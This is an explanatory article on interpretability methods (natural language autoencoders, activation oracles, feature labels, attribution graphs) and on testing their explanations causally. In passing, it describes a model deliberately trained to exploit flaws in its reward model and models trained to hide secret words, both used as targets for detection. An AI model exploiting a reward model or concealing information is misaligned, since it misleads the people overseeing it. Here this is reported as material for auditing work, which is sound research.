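# Using interpretability explanations to generate hypotheses for causal testing in neural networks

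## What an explanation, a hypothesis and a causal test are

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute between receiving an input and producing an output. A neural network is a program that runs on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training process sets automatically. Developers design the training process but do not write the resulting computation, and for the most part they cannot work it out by reading the parameters.

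Researchers now have tools that describe parts of a neural network's computation in ordinary words, but many of these descriptions are false. One response is to treat a description as a hypothesis about how the network works, and to believe it only if it passes an experiment on the network that could have shown it to be wrong. Most of this work concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

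### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It writes by repeating this, one token at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer then updates the list at every position in the text. The list at one layer and one position is an *activation*. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each activation (Ma and Rui, 2026, *Where's the Plan?*). A prompt of twenty tokens therefore produces more than six million unlabeled numbers.

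A layer does not overwrite the list it receives. It adds to it, and the running total that passes up through the layers is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step has added to it. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. If we trace the sum back to the first layer, an activation equals the token's original list of numbers plus everything that earlier parts of the network have added at that position. This is convenient for experiments because a researcher can remove or swap one part's contribution and let the rest of the network run.

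The two added terms stand for the two main kinds of *component*. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, then adds in a weighted mixture of what the stream holds at those tokens. A layer has many heads in parallel. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, applies the same transformation at every position separately, and Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming information and retrieving facts. Because an MLP has no access to other positions, if the activation at the end of a line of verse contains something about the word before it, an attention head carried it there.

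"Component" can also mean something smaller, such as a neuron, which is a single number in an activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often work instead with a *direction*, which is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in an activation. They can measure, raise or lower the pattern's strength. A *mechanism* is an arrangement of components that produces a behaviour.

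### One couplet

A rhyming couplet shows how an explanation, a hypothesis and a test differ. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 ends the second line with "rabbit". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) took the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They passed it through a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that turns an activation into text and rebuilds the activation from that text. The text kept mentioning a rabbit.

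An *explanation* is a readable statement about what a network represents or why it behaves as it does. Here the explanation is, in short, "the model is thinking of a rabbit", which fits several different situations. The model may have chosen its rhyme by the line break and use that choice at the end of the next line. The activation could instead represent a rabbit only because the text has just mentioned a carrot, with the model choosing its rhyme later. Or the activation may not represent a rabbit, because the half of the autoencoder that writes the description is a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it could infer things the activation does not encode.

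A *hypothesis* is a claim that one of these is true, in this case that the activation at the line break causes the second line to end in "rabbit". It names a place in the network and an effect on the output, and it would be false in either of the other two situations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) requires interpretability claims in general to be falsifiable in this way. The paper draws on Leavitt and Morcos, who argued in 2020 that attention heatmaps and similar pictures often build intuition without stating anything a result could contradict.

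Readable text can have the same defect. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a particular edit to a prompt changed a model's behaviour, and used a language model to judge whether the autoencoder's descriptions stated that link. The descriptions almost always covered both what was edited and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases. The researcher usually has to add the causal part of a hypothesis.

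A *causal test* then changes the activation, leaves the prompt alone, and checks the rhyme. If the hypothesis is right, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the activation should produce a line that ends in "mouse" or a word that rhymes with it. This happened in roughly half of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' attempts. *What's the plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming in language models, explains that if no plan were stored at a position, an intervention there would not change the later rhyme in a predictable way. The rhyme has to change to a target the experimenter chose beforehand, because any large enough change to an activation will disrupt the output, and gibberish is not evidence about which word the model had planned.

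Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, express the size of such an effect as a difference between two runs on the same input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(V = v \mid X = x) - m(\mathrm{do}(V = v') \mid X = x)$$

$V$ is the part under test, $v$ is the value it takes naturally, and $v'$ is the value the experimenter puts in its place. The "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes instead of one the network reaches by itself. The measure $m$ can be any single number from the run, here the probability that the line ends in "rabbit". If that probability is 0.9 in the ordinary run and 0.2 after the change, the indirect effect, IE, is 0.7. Because the experimenter changed only $V$ between the two runs, the difference must have come through $V$.

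*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls an explanation of an internal state faithful when it correctly describes the role that state plays in producing the output. A description can identify the state well enough to rebuild the activation accurately and still misstate or omit what the state does.

### Information present and information used

Much of the evidence about activations is correlational. The standard tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations alone. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. For example, an attention head that copies information from an earlier position may copy some that no later component reads.

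Ma and Rui checked this on couplets in fourteen open models from three families. They trained probes on the activation at the line break to predict the word that would end the second line, on average eight tokens later. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the new line, which looks much like planning. They then ran each model on a first line ending in, say, "fright", swapped in activations from a run whose line ended in "fear" (activation patching), and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme. The figures below come from swapping the activations in every layer at one position.

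| Model | Swap at the last word of line one | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The remaining eleven models, all smaller, gave between 0% and 7% at the line break. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore have information about the rhyme at the line break but make almost no use of it there, and they rely on the original rhyme word throughout. Ma and Rui suggest that attention may simply accumulate the information in passing. They used only five pairs of first lines, with twenty samples for each, so the percentages are rough, but a gap as wide as 67% against 2% is hard to explain by the small sample. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) likewise found that the line break had no causal effect on the rhyme in the open models it tested, across 8,640 composed lines. The same claim about a planned rhyme could be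 right about Gemma-3-27B and wrong about Qwen3-32B, and a successful probe would not distinguish the two cases.

Probes can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but replacing the activations flipped the answer. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the positions covering the objects, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the answer.

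In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used a method they called amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and then measures the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on that information.

Neuroscientists have run into the same difficulty. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a 2018 study of human vision that decoded an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, though only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. For neural networks, they recommend removing or altering the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

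### Decompose, describe, validate

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps. The first, decomposition, breaks the network into simpler parts. The obvious parts, such as neurons, heads and layers, do not correspond well to what the network represents, so much recent work learns a new set of parts from the activations instead. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set.

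To describe a part of a network, the researcher proposes what activates it, what happens downstream once it is active, or preferably both. The researcher then validates the description by testing whether it makes good predictions about the network. If it does not, the researcher revises the description, or sometimes the choice of parts.

Sharkey and colleagues treat a description as a candidate until it has passed the validation step. They write that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace" in the field.

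Using explanations to generate hypotheses involves description and validation. Some explanations also depend on decomposition. A label for a sparse autoencoder's direction requires someone to have found that direction first, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation at once. Causal tests are one form of validation. A researcher can also check whether a description predicts how strongly a part responds to new text, or try the method on a toy network built by hand. These checks are useful, but predicting when a part is active establishes only a correlation, and a claim about what causes a behaviour needs an intervention.

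### Why an unreliable explanation can still be useful

Nobody can try every intervention on a large model. Each layer, position and direction is a possible target, each target can take many values, and each attempt typically requires another run of the model. Researchers therefore need a shortlist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose using natural language autoencoders as a convenient way to generate hypotheses, then validating those hypotheses with other methods that may take more work. This approach can tolerate explanations that are quite often wrong, provided they take little work to produce and the later tests can reject the wrong ones.

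A little arithmetic shows how much then rests on the test. Suppose that 20 out of 100 suggested mechanisms are real and that the test passes 80% of the real ones, which makes 16. If it also passes 5% of the false ones, 4 of those get through, and a suggestion that has passed is right four times in five. If it passes 30% of the false ones, 24 get through, and a suggestion that has passed is more likely wrong than right. In general, with a share $p$ of real suggestions, a pass rate $s$ for real ones and a pass rate $f$ for false ones, the share of survivors that are real is

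$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

The explanations were equally unreliable in both cases. Only the test differed.

A natural language autoencoder mostly saves human effort, since nobody has to think of the right question before getting an answer. It still takes considerable computation, because it writes around 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to run one over every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

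Using explanations to suggest hypotheses and causal tests to check them has two weaknesses, even when the tests are very strict. First, tests can reject false hypotheses only after someone has proposed them, so a cause that no explanation mentions is never tested. Second, other sources can supply hypotheses with little effort. Anyone who reads the model's prompt and reply can propose causes without looking at activations, so explanations from inside the network are worth the extra work only if they suggest hypotheses this reader would have missed, or prevent enough failed tests to save more work than they take to produce.

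## How readable explanations of a network are produced

Researchers currently get readable explanations from five main sources: natural language autoencoders, activation oracles, feature labels, attribution graphs, and models trained to predict experimental results. Each relies on a different kind of evidence, which affects the hypotheses researchers can draw from it and the errors it is likely to contain.

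### Natural language autoencoders

Nobody knows in advance what an activation means, so there are no known correct descriptions to train a model on. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), are instead trained to produce descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the language model under study. One copy, the *target*, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation into a description. The third, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and outputs a list of numbers that should match the activation.

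The verbalizer's prompt contains one special token, and the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces that token's embedding. The rest of the prompt asks for four or five snippets of text describing the activation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description inside a short fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

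Plain copies of the target cannot do this. A verbalizer that has not been trained to take an activation in place of a word produces nonsense, and training from that point is unstable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut documents off at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text so far. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

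Claude sees the text but not the activation. The researchers ask Claude which features a language model would use to predict the next words, and what the model must be "thinking about". They acknowledge that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. When an NLA's description refers to what the target model expects or intends, that phrasing may partly come from Claude's summaries.

In the second phase the two halves train together, without summaries, to reduce the reconstruction error

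$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is an activation, AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many activations and sampled descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which each step moves its output a little closer to the true activation. This does not work for the verbalizer, because its output is a series of distinct words and there is no such thing as changing a word slightly. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. For each activation it writes several descriptions, the reconstructor converts each one back, and training makes the descriptions with smaller errors more likely. A penalty keeps the writing close to the style of the warm start.

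Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always predicting the average gives an error of 0.5, and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor.

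A finished description is a few short paragraphs of mixed quality. For the couplet about the carrot, the verbalizer identified the text as humorous verse. Its description included several possible endings that mention a rabbit, and a quoted line about a white jacket that is not in the prompt.

The content of a description also depends on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in the model that scored its answers. An NLA for a layer just before the midpoint produced text about those flaws, but NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way up did not. A researcher who had only the later layer's descriptions might never have thought of the right hypothesis. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced this problem on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by giving the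 verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a weighted mixture of activations from earlier positions. With a reward for accurate claims added late in training, the new version beat the standard one on most of their tests.

Training takes a lot of compute because it updates two large language models at once. For Gemma-3-27B, the second phase took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 processors each, about 576 processor-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Trained NLAs for that model and for Llama-3.3-70B are available on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. Its default limit is 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*).

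To use NLAs on long texts with less compute, Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Whether this works depends on how the information is spread across the text. They used models that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, which hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared mainly in descriptions of activations from the start of the model's reply, so averaging diluted it. When a model had made up a fact, signs of this appeared throughout the made-up passage, and averaging helped until the averaged stretch grew longer than the passage.

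### What reconstruction does not check

The loss does not measure whether a description is true or readable. The verbalizer could therefore lower the loss by developing a private code with the reconstructor. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE was still rising. The verbalizer could also lower the loss by copying out the original text, because the reconstructor begins as a copy of the target's early layers and could recompute the activation from that text.

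Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on activations from texts longer than the maximum description length, so a description could not copy the whole text. To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French before reconstructing the activations. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

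A description could achieve a high FVE by conveying only the most recent words of the text, while leaving out anything the model had inferred or planned. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last twelve tokens, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. Much of the variation between activations apparently comes from those recent words.

False statements can also help reconstruction. If a text is about the Korean royal court and the description names a king who is not in it, the name could still bring the reconstructor close to the right activation, because texts about that king probably produce similar activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points to this gap between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers also validate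 released NLAs by FVE. FVE is not an independent check, because training already pushes it up.

Reconstruction can improve even as the descriptions become less useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, every test score improved sharply over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating how the model had solved a maths problem and when a passage of prose was written. The researchers suggest that details useful to an investigator were replaced by details more useful for rebuilding the activation.

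They also tried rewarding accuracy directly. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each description from 1 to 9 by comparing it with the text and with several sampled continuations. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vague. For example, a notice about a Korean language programme was described as an announcement "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Applying the reward only for the last 50 steps made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with much less vagueness. However, the scoring ignored claims about the inner state of the model being described, which are the claims researchers most need to test, because Claude Opus 4.8 could not check them.

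The descriptions contain information that is hard to get by asking the model. Qwen3-8B judged a writer's native language, a blogger's age and a book's period more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This held for almost all of the 32 ways Bazzani and Mossing phrased the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both had only the text, so an investigator with a stronger model has less to gain from the descriptions.

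### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the target (training it further on a narrower set of examples). The prompt contains the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one activation to the residual stream at each placeholder, rescaled to match the overall size of what is already there.

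Unlike an NLA, an oracle learns from answers that its developers already have. The training set contained about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Questions about hidden instructions.** The target holds a conversation under an instruction such as "act like a pirate". The oracle receives activations from the conversation and answers questions about how the assistant behaves.
- **Classification.** The oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text from its activations, for instance whether a statement is true. The answers come from seven existing datasets.
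- **Context prediction.** The oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after them. Any text will do for this, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited.

Training the oracles took 10 hours on one H100 processor for Qwen3-8B and 90 processor-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. This is far less than an NLA needs, partly because the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that had learned secrets in later fine-tuning. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such models, but they matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tasks. They do not learn to express uncertainty and often answer even when they have little evidence.

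A researcher can ask an oracle directly about a property that an NLA may leave out, but the question also gives the oracle something to guess from. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and NLA descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether the model represented the user as Russian could have said yes simply because that sounded plausible. They also doubt that anyone would have thought to ask. An unprompted description is therefore better evidence that the idea came from the activation. In the group's experiments with oracles, rewording a question changed scores by up to ten percentage points.

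Like an NLA, an oracle may infer things that the activation does not encode. Anthropic's summary of the oracle research gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from the same facts and report "Irish", and a researcher would then look for a conclusion that the model never reached.

The oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, designed training questions to discourage this. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two, then write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. On their benchmark, where guessing scores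 zero, the new questions alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Adding activations from five neighbouring layers, training on the model's own writing and a stronger injected signal raised it to 0.435. The answers became more specific, but Bauer and colleagues describe the gain in capability as marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

Both tools can also describe the difference between two activations. To find out what fine-tuning changed, a researcher can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and subtract one activation from the other. NLAs train only on whole activations, so it was unclear whether they could describe a difference. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) first tested this with word arithmetic such as "king − man + woman". In four models, 80% to 87% of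 descriptions named the right answer at the most informative position, and the descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

Given the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's, the NLAs named the secret word for most Taboo models. Further reinforcement learning, with a bonus for descriptions that contained the right word, raised the rate of correct mentions from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on secret words held out from training. For Gemma-3-12B the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Broader changes were harder to describe. An agent investigating models trained to give bad financial, medical or sporting advice scored 2.67 out of 5 with NLA descriptions, 3.18 with an oracle's answers and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The NLA descriptions misled the agent because they tended to open with the genre and format of the text and mention the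 subject of the bad advice only in passing.

### Labels for neurons and features

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of directions, usually called *features*, with no indication of what they mean. Its training objective doesn't measure whether people can interpret them. To label a feature, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most strongly, looks for what they have in common, and writes a short description such as "city names". OpenAI researchers automated this with a language model in 2023, starting with the neurons of GPT-2, and others later applied the procedure to sparse autoencoder features.

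If the model sees only a feature's strongest examples, its label can miss what the feature does at ordinary strength. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore supplies up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the feature's range. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supplies examples with the active tokens marked, along with ten texts in which the feature stays inactive, and tells the model that the pattern may lie in the words before the marked tokens.

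A second step scores the label. A model receives the label and a new passage, and predicts whether the feature will be active. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, make such predictions part of choosing a label. For each candidate label $E$, a simulator model predicts how strongly the feature should respond to every token, and they keep the label whose predictions correlate best with the real activations:

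$$E^{*} = \arg\max_E \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(a(x,t),\, \hat{a}(x,t,E)\big)\right]$$

Here $a$ is the feature's actual activation at token $t$ of text $x$, and $\hat{a}$ is the simulator's prediction.

Scoring labels costs more than writing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), GPT-4.1 labelled 540 features from 40 examples each for about $5, and scoring the labels cost another $45. At the same rate, labelling and scoring the 131,000 features available for a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B would cost around $12,000. Lin and Chanin found that passing a feature's direction directly to an NLA's verbalizer sometimes produces a reasonable label more cheaply. They call the experiment unscientific and say they do not know why the method works.

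Even an accurate label describes only the text that activates a feature, not what the feature does to the model's output. A label may also describe something that tends to occur alongside the real trigger, and so can fail on a different kind of text. Labels are therefore a good way to choose which feature to intervene on, but the researcher still has to propose what the intervention will do.

### Attribution graphs

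An attribution graph is a diagram for one prompt and one output. Its nodes are features, and its arrows show estimates of how much each feature contributed to the next. The graph therefore includes the proposed causal links, which NLA descriptions almost always lack.

A transformer's MLPs are hard to trace through, so Anthropic's paper *Circuit Tracing* replaces them with a more readable component, a *cross-layer transcoder*. The transcoder is trained to imitate the MLPs' outputs using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The resulting model is called the *replacement model*. To draw a graph, researchers run a prompt, hold the attention weights at their values from the original model, and calculate how much each active feature adds to later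 features and to the output. They then remove the weak links and group related features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin", which suggests that the model first identifies the state and then looks up its capital.

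The route shown in the graph is a hypothesis about Claude, because the graph describes the replacement model. A transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different route, and its features may not match any part of the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened on the original model, replacing the Texas feature with a California one, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This probably would not have happened if Claude did not use the route in the graph. The test still depends partly on the replacement model, because the features come from the transcoder. The method also requires a great deal of human work for each prompt, in addition to training the transcoder.

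### Models trained on the results of experiments

All four methods described so far need a later experiment to establish a causal claim. Li and colleagues instead ran many activation-patching experiments on Qwen3-8B and trained an *explainer* model to predict the results. In a typical experiment, the prompt is "Paris is the capital of", and an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaces one of the original activations. The explainer receives the prompt, the new activation, and the position and layers where it goes. It then predicts whether Qwen's answer will change and, if so, to what.

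The researchers balanced the examples so that the answer changed in half of them. They compared Qwen3-8B trained on these results, a different model given the same training, and Qwen3-8B without this training. The figures are the percentage of predictions that were entirely correct.

| Explainer | Correct predictions about Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% |
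| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% |

Li and colleagues call the trained Qwen3-8B's ten-point advantage *privileged access*, meaning that a model explains its own computation better than another model can. They found a similar pattern when they removed a hint from the prompt instead of patching an activation.

Their results on feature labels suggest that the advantage may come from the explainer representing information in a similar way to the target, which a closely related model does about as well as the target itself. Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe its own features better than Qwen3-8B did, but the earlier Llama-3-8B described them just as well. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse than both 8B Llama models, but most of the gap closed when the researchers gave it a better initial translation between the target's activations and its own.

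Similarity may also reduce the number of labels needed for training. With 0.8% of the available features as training examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score at matching existing labels, so a small set of carefully made labels could provide much of the benefit of a larger one. The savings are less obvious for patching, because a single patch takes little more computation than another run of the target. Asking the explainer takes about as much, and its answers were wrong about a third of the time on simple factual sentences. The explainer would be more useful if it could quickly rank large numbers of possible interventions or predict the results of experiments that need a lot of computation. Li and colleagues want its explanations checked by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

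The table compares the five sources. The costs come from different models and cover different parts of the work, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Source | Output | What the user supplies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | A few paragraphs about one activation | No question | About 576 H100-hours for the main training phase on a 27B model; hundreds of tokens per activation |
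| Activation oracle | An answer about one or more activations | A question | 10 H100-hours to train for an 8B model; a short answer per question |
| Feature label | A phrase saying what activates a feature | No question | About 9 cents per feature with scoring, plus training the autoencoder |
| Attribution graph | A diagram of features and their estimated effects | A prompt and an output to explain | Training a transcoder, then much human work per prompt |
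| Explainer trained on interventions | A predicted experimental result | The intervention | Tens of thousands of training examples; a short answer per intervention |

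## How and how often the explanations are wrong

Most claims that current natural language autoencoders (NLAs) make about a text have no support in that text. Researchers call such claims *confabulations*. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counted them in the output of four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and checked each one against the text the target model had read up to that point. A claim failed if the text contradicted it or did not support it.

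The descriptions were still informative. Using only a description, the same judge answered multiple-choice questions about the text, such as its topic, sentiment or grammatical tense. It also picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
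| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

A description can be mostly false and still score well here, because answering a multiple-choice question takes only a little correct information. One of the texts identified Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. Its description offered several supposed real names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell, all of them wrong, but a reader would still learn that the text reveals somebody's full name. Invented details often help in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even the false claims made by their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 were usually related to the text.

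Lek and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions conveyed more than a general topic. They paired similar texts that answer the same question differently. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" The judge gave the correct answer a higher probability when it had the description of the right text than when it had the description of the other text. However, about three quarters of that difference came from the wrong description misleading the judge, and only a quarter came from the right one helping.

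The failure rates in the table depend on a strict standard. The judge saw the text but not the activation, so it would reject a true report of something the model had associated with the text if the text did not imply it. It also skipped predictions of what comes next and statements about the model's hidden computation. The rates therefore do not cover the "rabbit" in the couplet about the carrot, which is a prediction.

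### Whether training adds false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training on three Claude models. Lek and colleagues then trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and on all three the rate rose as reconstruction improved. There was some reason to expect the rate to fall, because training for reconstruction should favour true claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim generally damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one.

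The two experiments used different models, and the open ones are small. They also used different judges, and the summaries for the warm start came from a Qwen model in one case and Claude Opus 4.5 in the other. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction quality and a "confabulation index", but half of that index counts writing defects such as repetition and unfinished sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw writing quality decline, so the index makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Counted separately, the share of unsupported claims still rose by up to 11 percentage points. Neither experiment shows whether the models, the warm start or the judge accounts for the difference in results.

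After training, the new NLAs had failure rates of 78% to 84%. If reconstruction training added at most 11 points, about two thirds or more of the claims were already unsupported after the warm start, before that training began. The disagreement about reconstruction training therefore concerns a fairly small share of the unsupported claims.

Training for reconstruction also does little to remove false claims from the warm start. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) replaced the usual warm-start summaries with entirely implausible ones. The resulting NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

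### Why a false detail costs so little

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. The method changes one claim in a description $z$ to a different value, leaves the rest alone, and runs the reconstructor again. The dependence on a claim $c$ is the resulting drop in the score:

$$\Delta \tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

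Here $z_{\neg c}$ is the edited description, and $\tilde{r}$ measures how closely the reconstruction matches the activation, with 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. Descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA scored 0.84 on average. When Dingeto flipped 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% of the flips lowered the score by more than 0.05, and 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02.

Dingeto treats these figures as a lower bound, because the reconstruction responds weakly even to content that is certainly in the activation. In a control, a related test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If flipping misses claims at a similar rate, the true share would be closer to 7%. The edits must also change only the claim. One editing model often also rewrote the surrounding words, which inflated the apparent dependence about sevenfold, so Dingeto used another model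 whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

The score depends mostly on the general meaning of a description. Paraphrasing the description kept 89% of the score, and masking minor words such as "the" and "of" kept 85%, but masking the content words kept only 4%. An NLA can therefore get the subject right, fill in the details almost at random, and lose very little of its score.

The explanations contain false claims partly because many of the details are missing from the activation. After correction for guessing, probes on single activations recovered specific facts only about 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the general subject. The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write detailed summaries, so it has to guess any details the activation does not contain. Having a judge pick the most truthful of five descriptions reduced the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

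Missing information explains only some of the errors. Dingeto trained a small model, Pythia-160M, further with an added objective that kept 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations. When a new verbalizer for this model said that one of those words was in the text, it was right about 44% to 46% of the time. A probe that found as many of the words was right about 80% of the time, so the verbalizer failed to report information that was available to it.

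Lek and colleagues identify a further weakness, which would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. The reconstructor has to give a single answer, and its best answer is the average direction of all the activations that fit the description. If every activation has length 1 and $\mu$ is their average, the smallest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the two remaining directions still average to zero. The error therefore stays at 2, the same as with no description, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a description that is true and useful.

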